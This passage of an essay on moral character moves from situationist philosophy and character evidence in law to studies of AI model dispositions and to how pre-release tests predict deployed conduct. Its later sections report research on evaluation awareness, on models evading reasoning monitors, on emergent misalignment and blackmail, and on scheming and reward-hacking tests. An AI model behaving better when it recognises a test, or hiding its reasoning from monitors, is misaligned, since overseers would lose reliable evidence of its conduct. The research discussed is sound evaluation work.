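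His theorem shows that this effect is tiny when the number of situations is large. To count as fragmented, a person must perform enough deplorable acts to pass one threshold and enough admirable acts to pass another. Seeing one deplorable act can make fragmentation more likely only if she would otherwise have fallen exactly one act short of passing the first threshold. It can make fragmentation less likely only if an admirable act in that situation would have taken her past the second. With many situations, anyone's total is very unlikely to fall exactly one act short of either threshold. With 1,000 situations and a 64 percent chance of a deplorable act in each, one observation changes the probability that she is fragmented by less than one percentage point.

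The theorem assumes full independence and the same probabilities in every situation. Vranas drops the second assumption without much difficulty. He admits he has no rigorous proof for approximate independence, but thinks it would be strange if a small departure from full independence made a large difference.

The argument is weakest where it infers from low correlations that acts are nearly independent. Suppose 10 people in 100 would never act deplorably, and each of the other 90 would do so in two out of three difficult situations, with chance deciding which. The correlation between conduct in any two situations is then only about .17, well below Hartshorne and May's .26. If deplorable acts occurred at the same overall rate but independently, about 3 people in 100 would get through four such situations without one. In this example about 11 would, including the 10 who never act deplorably.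 An observer could therefore be about 90 percent confident that someone who got through all four was one of those 10. So a short, varied record can identify the exceptions quite well even when correlations between pairs of acts are low.

This example makes the observer's task easier than it would be in practice, since real exceptions would not be perfect and real situations would differ in difficulty. Someone who avoids deplorable acts also might be intermediate rather than good. But the example shows that the consistency studies alone do not establish step 2. Vranas's better defence is that we see even old friends in only a few recurring situations. Few of us have watched an old friend face four different kinds of serious temptation. These limited observations make goodness hard to detect, and people who observe more could do better.

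Even if a profile ranks people accurately, the ranking doesn't show whether someone is good or bad. In an example from Vranas, 70 percent of people are indeterminate and 21 percent are intermediate, so at most 9 percent are good. In that case, someone who is better than 80 percent of people may still not be good.

### Blame for an act

People sometimes deserve credit or blame for an act that does not match their profile. Vranas describes a man who would be a coward in every dangerous situation except one. That situation is the only danger he ever meets, and he acts heroically in it. He is not brave, but he may still deserve a medal. Similarly, the word "murderer" applies only to people who have murdered someone, no matter how likely other people are to do so.

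A prediction that someone will do wrong is not a reason to blame them. Suppose Nora, a sales manager who pads her expense claims, has a 90 percent chance of padding the next one. Until she submits it, she has done nothing wrong with that claim and may still decide to be honest. If her manager docked her pay in advance, he would be punishing her for something she had not done and, in one case out of ten, would never do. He could fairly blame her only for the claims she had already padded.

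A profile can still provide evidence about blame. If Nora says that she entered a taxi fare twice by accident, a long record of similar errors makes her excuse less believable. A profile of how people in general behave can also help show whether the situation excuses an act. Vranas accepts that it may not be deplorable to reveal state secrets under a kind of torture that nearly everyone gives in to. But he denies that an act is excusable just because nearly everyone would do it, and cites the doctors in Nazi camps who selected prisoners for the gas chambers. The percentage who give in to torture matters because it is evidence of how hard the torture is to resist, but we still need a moral view about how far difficulty excuses an act.

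*When Actions Speak Volumes* (Uhlmann, Zhu and Diermeier, 2014), a study of outrage over racial bigotry, found that people can judge someone's character more harshly for a bigoted act than the act's wrongness or harm alone would explain. This makes sense if they treat the act as a sign of what else the person would do. But it would be unfair to punish the act more severely because of what it seems to reveal, since the wrongdoer would be punished partly for conduct that is only predicted.

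### Character as evidence in court

Rule 404 of the United States Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars using evidence of a person's character to show that he acted in line with it on a particular occasion. If Nora were on trial for one false claim, prosecutors could not tell the jury about ten earlier ones to argue that she is the sort of person who makes false claims.

The rule has several exceptions. A defendant may offer evidence of a relevant good trait, and the prosecution may then rebut it. Defendants may also offer some evidence about an alleged victim's character, and separate rules cover the truthfulness of witnesses. Prosecutors may use earlier acts to prove something other than character, such as motive, intent, knowledge, identity or the absence of a mistake. If Nora said she had misread the form, the ten earlier claims might therefore be admitted. Congress added further exceptions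 in the 1990s for cases of sexual assault and child molestation.

The official notes to the rule explain the general ban by quoting a California law commission, which considered character evidence weak proof and potentially very prejudicial. The commission also thought that such evidence distracts jurors from what happened and lets them reward good people and punish bad ones whatever the evidence in the case shows. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court said that courts exclude character evidence because juries give it too much weight, not because it is irrelevant. The low correlations between single acts support the commission's doubts about the value of character evidence, but the other reasons for excluding it would still apply if character predicted conduct well.

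English criminal courts admit much more. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, prosecutors can use evidence of "bad character", including past misconduct, through several routes. One allows evidence that the defendant has a propensity to commit offences of the kind charged, an inference that Rule 404 usually forbids. An English jury might therefore hear about Nora's ten earlier claims simply because they make an eleventh more likely. A judge must exclude evidence offered this way if it would make the trial too unfair. In *R v Hanson* (2005), the Court of Appeal added that a single earlier conviction will often not show a propensity, and that judges should warn juries not to rely too heavily on a defendant's record.

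The English approach makes better use of prediction, but it relies on jurors to give a propensity the right weight, which is hard. Suppose one of 20 employees submitted an anonymous false claim, and Nora is 16 times as likely to do such a thing as each of the other 19. The chance that she did it is 16 in 35, or about 46 percent, so somebody else is slightly more likely to have done it. Jurors who heard only that she was 16 times as likely as a colleague might feel sure of her guilt. If a colleague did it, Nora deserves no punishment for that claim, whatever she has done before.

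### Caution and trust without a verdict

Nora's manager can ask her for receipts without first proving that she padded her last claim. He can reasonably predict that some of her claims will be false, and checking them protects the firm with little inconvenience to her. The request would make sense even if her behaviour came from a brain injury for which she was not to blame, but docking her pay as a penalty would not. A good way to tell precaution from punishment is to ask whether the measure would still be reasonable if the person were blameless.

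Precaution also needs a moral premise, because even an accurate forecast doesn't determine how much inconvenience one person should bear to protect others. That depends partly on how many honest people the measure would also affect, and they can be most of the people a test flags. Asking everyone for receipts spreads the burden and accuses nobody. Dismissing Nora because of a questionnaire would harm her far more and would require much stronger evidence.

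A friend can trust Nora with a £200 loan because she has always repaid her friends, without deciding whether she is a good person. Vranas recommends replacing overall verdicts with judgements of this kind, which he calls *local evaluations*. For example, we can regard a colleague as good insofar as he is regularly nice at work, while remembering that he might behave quite differently elsewhere. Vranas thinks local evaluations serve most of the purposes of overall verdicts, including helping us decide whom to spend time with and whom to avoid.

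He also thinks that remembering how mixed people are can make us more careful about the situations we create. Someone who doubts how he would behave under temptation may avoid it instead of trusting his character. Similarly, Nora's employer could give her a company card that records each fare, so she has less opportunity to invent one.

Some institutions still judge whether a person is good. Vranas notes that the United States requires applicants for citizenship to have "good moral character". If officials mainly want to know whether an applicant will commit crimes, they could predict that directly and check their predictions against what happens. If they want to reserve citizenship for good people, they need a defensible standard of goodness and evidence from a much wider range of situations than a criminal record covers.

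## Do AI models have stable behavioural dispositions?

Researchers can quickly give a language model the same personality questionnaire thousands of times, and many teams have done so. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this work, early models such as GPT-3 often scored high on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, while recent ones score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. These scores may not predict how a model behaves, because psychologists wrote the questionnaires for people, and a score can be consistent without measuring the trait it is named after.

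### One model playing 1,250 people

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues argued carefully in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) that the questionnaires can work. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025. The researchers tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families.

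A *prompt* is the text that a model responds to. Each prompt in this study contained a short autobiography (one mentions a job in an animal shelter), one statement from a questionnaire, and a rating scale. The researchers combined 50 autobiographies with different wordings of the instructions to make 1,250 versions of every question, and treated each version as a separate respondent.

They then ran the checks that psychologists run on human questionnaires. Answers to statements about the same trait had to be consistent with one another. Scores on a 300-statement Big Five questionnaire had to correlate with scores for the same traits on a 44-statement one, and those correlations had to exceed the correlations with other traits by at least .40 on average. The scores also had to relate to scores on 11 other tests about as strongly as human scores do.

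Some models passed under some prompts, and the evidence was stronger for larger models and for those post-trained to follow instructions. The researchers could also raise or lower a trait through nine levels by putting adjectives in the prompt, and the change appeared in social media posts the models wrote.

The 1,250 "respondents" for each model differed only in their prompts, so a high correlation between the two questionnaires means that a model playing a sociable person on one also plays a sociable person on the other. Keeping 1,250 roles distinct would take skill, but it would reveal little about the model's own character. The posts are evidence that a role carries over from a questionnaire to another task, which is useful to anyone who writes prompts, but not that a model has a personality when nobody assigns it one.

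### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) left out the autobiographies and treated each of 56 models as a single respondent. It compared the models' answers to a 300-statement Big Five questionnaire with those of 20,993 people.

Good questionnaires mix *forward* statements, where agreement raises the score for a trait, with *reverse* statements, where agreement lowers it. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward and "I keep my cool" is reverse. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Someone with a *response bias*, a tendency to choose one end of a scale or one labelled option regardless of the question, might agree with both.

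Meyer and colleagues write each answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here *x* is the number chosen and *m* is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The respondent's level of the trait is *θ* (theta), *b* is their response bias, and *ε* is noise. The sign *k* is +1 for a forward statement and −1 for a reverse one. Ignoring noise, the answer to a forward statement is therefore θ + b and the answer to a reverse statement is 6 − θ + b. Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

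θ = 3 + (forward − reverse) / 2

b = (forward + reverse) / 2 − 3

| Invented respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait (θ) | Bias (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious, no bias | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Neither anxious nor calm, leans towards high numbers | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Anxious, leans towards high numbers | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The second respondent would score 4 out of 5 for neuroticism on a questionnaire made up only of statements about worry, but 2 on one made up only of statements about calm, because the researcher would reverse the answer of 4. So whoever chose the statements could make the same model look anxious or relaxed.

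With many respondents, the correlation between their average forward answers and their average reverse answers shows whether the trait or bias has the larger influence. Differences in the trait move the two averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias move them in the same direction. If *T* is the variance of the trait, *B* is the variance of the bias, and the two are independent, the correlation is (B − T) / (B + T). Adding 1 and halving the result gives B / (B + T), the share of the variation that comes from bias.

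For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 among people and +.68 among models. Bias therefore accounts for 9 percent of the differences between people and 84 percent of the differences between models. Across all five traits, bias accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 percent of those between models. Five models answered every statement with the same number, but leaving them out did not reverse any of the correlations.

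Games with money did no better, because a model that always picks option B in a choice between lotteries looks daring when B is the risky choice and cautious when A is. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks about personality and risk, models seemed consistent almost exactly to the extent that the items were all scored in the same direction. The correlation between the share of reversed items and apparent consistency was −.95, compared with −.41 for people. When instruments had a balance of regular and reversed items, the models' consistency fell to about zero. The usual reliability statistic rises whenever answers move together, so it had been counting response bias as consistency.

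The ten proprietary models were less biased than the 46 open ones, though still more biased than the average person. The open models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but size made little difference to how biased they were.

### What a bad questionnaire leaves open

Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. Many of the statements they used, such as "I like to go to parties", make little sense for a computer program, and a test that doesn't suit models could give useless results even if models have dispositions.

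Their percentages also describe differences between models. Suppose every clerk in a shop returns excess change in 95 of 100 cases, but some write their reports in large letters and others in small ones. Each clerk has a strong tendency to return the money, yet all the variation in the reports comes from handwriting. Similarly, if developers train their models towards similar conduct, the models could have strong tendencies that explain little of the variation between them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint of the scale, where a respondent with no tendency either way would be. But most of the models were small, and larger ones may score further from the midpoint.

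In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered them five times in Chinese and five times in English. Most models scored high on concern for others and low on dominance, sadistic impulses and excuses for wrongdoing. Each model's answers were consistent enough for the researchers to identify the model from them, although the profiles shifted with the language and the wording of the instructions.

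Recognising a model by its answers does not show that the answers measure honesty or kindness. Meyer and colleagues found that response biases were stable within a model, especially within one questionnaire, so a model might be recognisable by its bias alone. A stable bias is still a disposition, though not the one the questionnaire is supposed to measure, and it could matter a great deal to someone who uses a model to grade essays from 1 to 5.

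Shao and colleagues also got no valid answer to 13 percent of items overall, ranging from 2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. On one extraversion scale, 36 percent of answers were missing, compared with fewer than 4 percent on the scales for dominance and sadistic impulses. A model may refuse, treat the question as inapplicable or answer in the wrong format, and the count does not separate these. Still, the pattern fits the suspicion that questions about parties and feelings are unsuitable for models.

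### What models claim and what they advise

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared how models describe themselves with the advice they give. The researchers took statements from human questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and turned them into statements about giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that upset people try to do the same. From 155 such statements they made 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with one option that fitted the statement and one that went against it.

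In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but has not checked their savings or work schedule. All the people asked preferred to wait, while the model Grok 4 recommended booking at once. Ten people judged each dilemma, and 25 models answered each one 20 times in their own words. Another model sorted the answers, and its sorting matched the researchers' in all 100 cases they checked.

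To compare models' self-ratings with their advice, the researchers used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70 percent of people agreed, because otherwise a model might simply be recognising the sensible answer. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This contrast is limited evidence against the self-ratings, because a rating from 1 to 7 can't be converted into a percentage of dilemmas, and choosing the impulsive option 55 percent of the time is not particularly reckless when people themselves are split. A better reason to distrust the self-ratings is that they often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice than others.

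Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, report a similar gap for a wider range of traits. They had 22 models rate themselves on 464 scales between opposites, such as "cruel" and "kind", and compared the results with ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The closed-source models described themselves coherently, and their nearest matches included the android Data from *Star Trek*. But models that rate themselves as precise also invent facts, and those that rate themselves as obedient sometimes fail to follow instructions when they work on their own. Prama and colleagues conclude that self-ratings are not neutral measurements of behaviour, because the same training shapes both. A model may have learned to describe itself as the assistant its developers wanted without always behaving that way.

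Although the self-ratings were poor predictors, the advice was very stable. Even on dilemmas that split people evenly, on average more than 91 percent of a model's answers recommended the same action. This is stability in a narrow sense, since the model saw exactly the same dilemma each time. It is also unfair to compare this consistency with disagreement among ten different people, because one person asked 20 times would probably repeat the same answer too. Taubenfeld and colleagues made a fairer comparison by taking one answer from each of ten models from different families. Average agreement among those models was at least 83 percent, however divided people were.

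So models can have strong tendencies that hardly distinguish them from one another. A profile that includes "recommends confronting a colleague who spreads rumours" might predict one model's advice well, but the average of the other models' advice would predict it nearly as well. Advice is also only one kind of conduct, so a model's impulsive advice about someone else's holiday does not show how it would act if it were booking the holiday itself.

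### Foul smells and moral choices

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, borrowed an idea from situationist experiments on people, such as the one with a dime in a phone booth. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but irrelevant to the moral question that followed. A text might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The model then had to choose, for example, whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run or ignore them.

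The main measure was the probability of choosing the action that follows a common moral rule, as a share of the combined probability of the two actions:

moral share = p(follows rule) / [p(follows rule) + p(breaks rule)]

The researchers presented each pair of actions in both orders and averaged the results, so a preference for answering "A" or "B" would not count as a moral preference. This deals with one of the problems Meyer and colleagues describe.

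In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, unpleasant texts lowered the moral share by more than 30 percentage points, even in cases with an obvious right answer. Pleasant and neutral texts also lowered it. In the obvious cases, the largest average gap between unpleasant and neutral texts in any model was a little over 10 points, so roughly 20 points of Llama's drop must have come from adding a story, whatever its mood. Llama's behaviour was still inconsistent, but this looks more like confusion than an effect of mood.

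Other results were smaller:

- Among the texts, the unpleasant ones produced the lowest moral share in all four of the main models. For GPT-4.1, by far the best known of the four, the fall from the version with no text was statistically significant only in the obvious cases.
- When models judged other people's conduct, unpleasant texts generally made them harsher, but GPT-4.1 showed no significant change on either of the two sets of questions.
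- Images had similar effects, but none shifted the average by more than about 1.6 points.

Telling models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help. Letting them reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. One model's written reasoning, which suggests a cause, was about what a person in a bad mood would be *likely* to do rather than what the person ought to do. If models learn from stories in which a bad day leads to bad behaviour, a bad smell may lead them to predict bad behaviour next.

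This experiment gave each model the same dilemma with and without the smell, rather than comparing different groups as the human experiments did, so it could show how much the situation changed each model's choices. GPT-4.1's choices usually changed little. Three of the four main models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, so the result for Llama is a poor guide to the systems most people use. The researchers' comparisons of larger and smaller models showed no consistent trend with size.

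### A hundred roles

Unlike a smell, an instruction to play someone else probably should change a moral answer. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) asked 15 models to answer a 30-question survey about moral values while playing each of 100 characters. They asked every question ten times per character, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

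They measured two kinds of variation in the answers, which ran from 0 to 5. *Robustness* is how consistently a model answers the same question when playing the same character, calculated as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of its repeated answers. *Susceptibility* is how much its answers change with the character, calculated as the average standard deviation between characters.

| | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
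|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | about 3.3 (DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast) | about 108 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 33 |
| Susceptibility | about 0.66 | about 1.04 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 1.6 |

Within a single role, repeated answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically varied by about 0.01 points, and those from Grok 4 by about 0.3. Changing the role moved every model's answers by roughly two-thirds of a point to one point. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the variation between roles was therefore at least 70 times the variation within a role. Someone who tested it in only one role would find its answers almost perfectly stable, but could be badly wrong about its answers in another.

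Model family accounted for about 96 percent of the variation in robustness (measured on a logarithmic scale), which Costa and colleagues take as evidence that post-training determines it. This is plausible but not established, since models from one company usually share much of their earlier training too. The size of the gap also depends on the *temperature*, a setting for how random the choice of each word is, which the researchers set very low, at 0.1. At zero, every model would repeat itself perfectly and the ratio would be meaningless. A smaller flaw is that the paper names Llama 4 Scout as the least susceptible model in one place and GPT-4o Mini in another.

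The scores came from questionnaire answers rather than actions. They were plain averages of the ratings, so a tendency to give high ratings would raise all of them. High susceptibility is also not clearly a fault, because a model that gave the same moral answers when playing a monk and when playing a gangster would be failing at the task.

### Training that spreads

The studies so far observe how models respond to prompts. Researchers can also change the model itself and see which kinds of conduct change together. If a model's honesty about code and its attitude to violence were separate habits, training one should not affect the other.

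Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes gave malicious advice or claimed that AI should enslave humanity. On eight questions the researchers selected, it gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did.

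The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for a class on security. The code was the same, so faulty code alone did not cause the effect. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant secretly harming its users, and this affected its answers on other subjects. This is some of the best evidence that different kinds of bad conduct in a model can share a cause, as they would if it had something like a global trait.

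But about four in five answers to the selected questions were still acceptable. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, only about 6 percent of answers were bad. A smaller model, GPT-4o Mini, showed almost no effect unless it had to format its answers as code. A broad cause can therefore be real and still predict any single answer badly, much as a person's long record predicts their next act only moderately well. If each answer independently had a 6 percent chance of being bad, a tester who asked ten questions would see no bad answers 54 percent of the time.

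Other researchers have looked for such causes inside the model. A language model computes thousands of internal numbers at each step, and a *direction* is a pattern of raising some of them and lowering others. In the 2025 "persona vectors" paper, Chen, Arditi and colleagues told models to display a trait, such as flattery or malice, and then told them to avoid it. They found a direction for the trait by subtracting the average internal numbers in the second condition from those in the first. Adding this direction to the model's internal numbers strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait.

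Such *steering* shows that a direction can produce a trait, but not that it does so in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by retraining models on various kinds of flawed data. The further the retraining moved a model along a direction, the more strongly the model tended to show the trait afterwards, with correlations between .76 and .97.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) describes work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found internal patterns for concepts of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing these patterns altered how often the model flattered users, resorted to blackmail or cheated to get a high score on a task. This resembles Miller's mixed traits, in which a single influence such as guilt can affect behaviour in many settings.

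### Whether such a system has a character

Zare accepts that these internal patterns influence what a model does, but denies that current language models have character. On this view, character requires three further things:

1. *Regulatory embodiment*: something must be at stake for the system. A robot with a flat battery has to stop, whereas a model can ignore or contradict a sentence saying that its battery is flat.
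2. *Temporal continuity*: experience must change the system in lasting ways. Courage develops through repeated encounters with fear, and a log of past conversations that a model can look up is not the same as having been changed by them.
3. *An integrated self-model*: the system's values must belong to a lasting organisation that tracks its own history and commitments. A persona that a new prompt can replace does not count.

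Each condition needs the others. A system with something at stake but no continuity would have only passing feelings, while one with continuity but nothing at stake would be a database. Zare argues from this that acceptable outputs are weak evidence of good values, because the same conduct can come from a lasting commitment or from a habit that breaks when the incentives change. Aristotle distinguished virtue from self-mastery for a similar reason.

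Someone who only wants predictions can accept all of this. A sugar cube has no stakes, memories or values, but it is still disposed to dissolve in water. If a model recommends the same course of action in 18 of 20 conversations, a user can rely on that tendency without deciding whether there is an agent behind it. Zare uses "character" for dispositions that belong to an agent and that others can assess as virtuous or vicious. A predictive profile can describe a model's tendencies without implying that it has character in this sense.

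The two questions overlap, though, because Zare's second and third conditions concern what holds a disposition in place, and a forecaster needs to know how long it will last. Zare cites Kovač and colleagues (2024), who gave models different characters to play and ranked the characters by the values they expressed. The rankings became less stable as conversations grew longer. If nothing in a model maintains its values, a profile based on single questions might still be accurate for single questions but become unreliable over a day's work. Researchers can test this by observing models' conduct, without settling what character is.

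Zare also separates how a system acts on its view of a situation from whether that view is correct. A model could behave worse than another with the same dispositions because it misreads the situation. The model that treated a bad mood as relevant to a moral question may have had this problem. If it mistook a question about what is right for one about what people usually do, retraining its values would not help much.

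### Which thing has the disposition

It is usually obvious whose conduct a profile of a person describes, but a profile of an AI system could describe the conduct of at least three different things. Suppose a chain of shops uses a language model to answer complaints. The chain instructs it to be a cheerful assistant called Max and gives it a tool for paying refunds.

| What might have the disposition | What it consists of | What its profile could predict |
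|---|---|---|
| The trained model | The parameters fixed by training | How conduct changes with the role, language and instructions |
| The persona | Max, as the model plays him | Conduct for as long as the model stays in the role |
| The whole system | The model with its instructions, memory and tools | How often the chain's customers get the refunds they are owed |

Meyer and colleagues chose to study the trained model in its default state, though they acknowledge that what counts as an individual model is an open question. Costa and colleagues' results show that this choice is limiting, because a model's answers without a role are only one point in a wide range. Max's answers could be elsewhere in that range.

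Some evidence suggests that the disposition belongs to the persona. When Costa and colleagues averaged over all the models, one persona raised the scores for authority and purity, and another lowered the scores for most moral values. Part of the pattern therefore came from the persona, regardless of the model. But the same persona was about 30 times steadier in some models than in others, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

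The whole system matters most to the chain, because only the whole system pays refunds. Suppose it pays 97 of every 100 refunds that customers are owed, but only 80 after the chain adds an instruction to keep costs down. The trained model's parameters have not changed, so it would be odd to say that the model has become less honest. It is better described as having always had an if-then pattern, like those of the children at the summer camp: if the instructions stress cost, it refuses more refunds. This pattern belongs to the model, although each refund rate belongs to a complete system.

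On this view, the candidates are compatible, but whoever writes a profile has to specify which one it describes. A profile of the whole system is easy to use but goes out of date when anyone edits the instructions. A profile of the trained model lasts longer, until the developer retrains the model, but it requires testing under many different instructions.

A product name is a poor guide to whether the model is still the same. Shao and colleagues found nearly identical questionnaire profiles for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but clearly different ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also from a single company. The two Gemini models differed, for example, in how far they endorsed excuses for wrongdoing and approved of harming some people to help others. If the chain switched to a cheaper model from the same company, Max might greet customers just as cheerfully, but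 the chain would have to count the refunds again.

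## How can tests of an AI model predict its conduct in use?

The chain that uses Max, the AI complaints assistant, can give it the same complaint a thousand times in an afternoon. Each run starts with the same instructions and no memory of the earlier ones, so stability is easy to measure in a model. It is harder to measure in a person. A shop that wants to know how often a clerk returns excess change has to wait for customers to overpay, and no researcher can put the clerk in exactly the same situation twice.

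Cross-situational consistency is harder to measure. Running a complaint about a kettle a thousand times shows how Max handles kettle complaints. To learn how Max treats customers in general, the chain has to test it in other situations, and the result will depend on which ones the chain chooses. But the chain would be counting acts, which avoids the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found in questionnaires.

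### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the chain worries that Max might give one customer's address to another. It runs 300 test conversations, and Max never does. If Max's true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

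For 300 runs, *p* is just under 1 percent. A model that failed 1 percent of the time would get through 300 runs without a failure only about 5 percent of the time, so a clean result would be surprising if the rate were any higher. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 runs can't show that. If the rate is 1 percent, the model would leak about 10,000 addresses in a million conversations.

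| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

This calculation assumes that the conversations are independent. Suppose the chain wrote only 15 conversations and ran each one 20 times. If Max nearly always repeats itself, like the models that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested, the 300 runs give the chain evidence about only 15 situations. The upper bound on the share of situations in which Max fails is then about 18 percent.

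The tests also have to resemble actual use. Suppose that in 2 of every 100 real conversations, someone presses Max for another customer's address, perhaps claiming to be her husband, and Max gives it out half the time. Its failure rate in use is then 1 percent. If the chain's testers wrote only ordinary complaints, Max could pass three million tests without a failure. If half of the tests were requests like this, it would fail 25 percent of them. Each result is accurate only for the mix of situations the testers chose.

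According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93 percent of the time in a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, compared with 94.49 percent for its predecessor. The failure rate therefore fell from 5.51 to 0.07 percent. But a honeypot deliberately tempts the model to misbehave, so we can't use that rate to predict 700 violations in a million ordinary tasks.

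Finally, the bound no longer holds if the developer retrains the model, even for an unrelated purpose, as Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code suggests. Adding a new tool can also invalidate it. If Max had no access to addresses during the tests, its clean record is no guide to what it will do once the chain connects it to the customer database. Developers usually report their tests of a new model in a system card. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

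### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's recognition that someone is testing it. Like faking by job applicants, it can make conduct in the test better than conduct afterwards. But a model need not want anything for this to happen, because training could have taught it to be more careful in situations that look like tests.

The more often a model recognises that it is being tested, the more its test results can understate its failure rate in use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2 percent of its tasks in use, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 27 percent of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 1.46 percent, which is tolerably close to the true rate. If it recognises 99 percent, they will measure 0.02 percent, a hundredth of the true rate.

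Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can search this text for remarks about being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. More recently, according to Forkast, Apollo found them in 43 percent of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may only have mentioned them less often.

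In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared three measures for GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model. For the first, they showed a separate copy of the model a finished conversation and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. For the second, they searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). For the third, they searched for any reasoning about how people would oversee or grade it.

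| Source of the conversation | Copy classed it as a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the people in charge) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

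The first column shows what the model can recognise when asked, which may be more than it notices while working. Its judgements seemed to rest largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The second column excludes any recognition the model doesn't write down. For the tests of reward hacking, an evaluator could therefore report either 1 percent or 100 percent as "evaluation awareness".

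Comparisons of models' awareness of being tested also depend on how that awareness is measured. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 11.25 percent of the variation in such measurements came from which model had written the examples of real use, and that using a different writer could change how the tested models ranked. It also found that a question that detects awareness well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

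Evaluation awareness does not seem to be going away. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on that reasoning to learn what the model has noticed.

### Tests built from real conversations

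Testers can make a test more realistic by removing obvious signs, using ordinary requests and giving the model tools that respond as real ones would. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, went further and started from real conversations:

1. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message.
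2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. Another model checked each reply for 20 known kinds of misconduct. A separate automated audit looked for new kinds.
4. The share of bad replies became the forecast. After release, the researchers applied the same checks to real conversations with the new model.

A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 percent of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for conversations from real use (5.38 percent).

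Across three models, forecast and actual rates of misconduct correlated at .91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misconduct are far more common than others in every model, so a forecast of no change could also correlate highly. Williams and colleagues tested that forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation beat it on 11 of the 20 kinds of misconduct but was no better overall.

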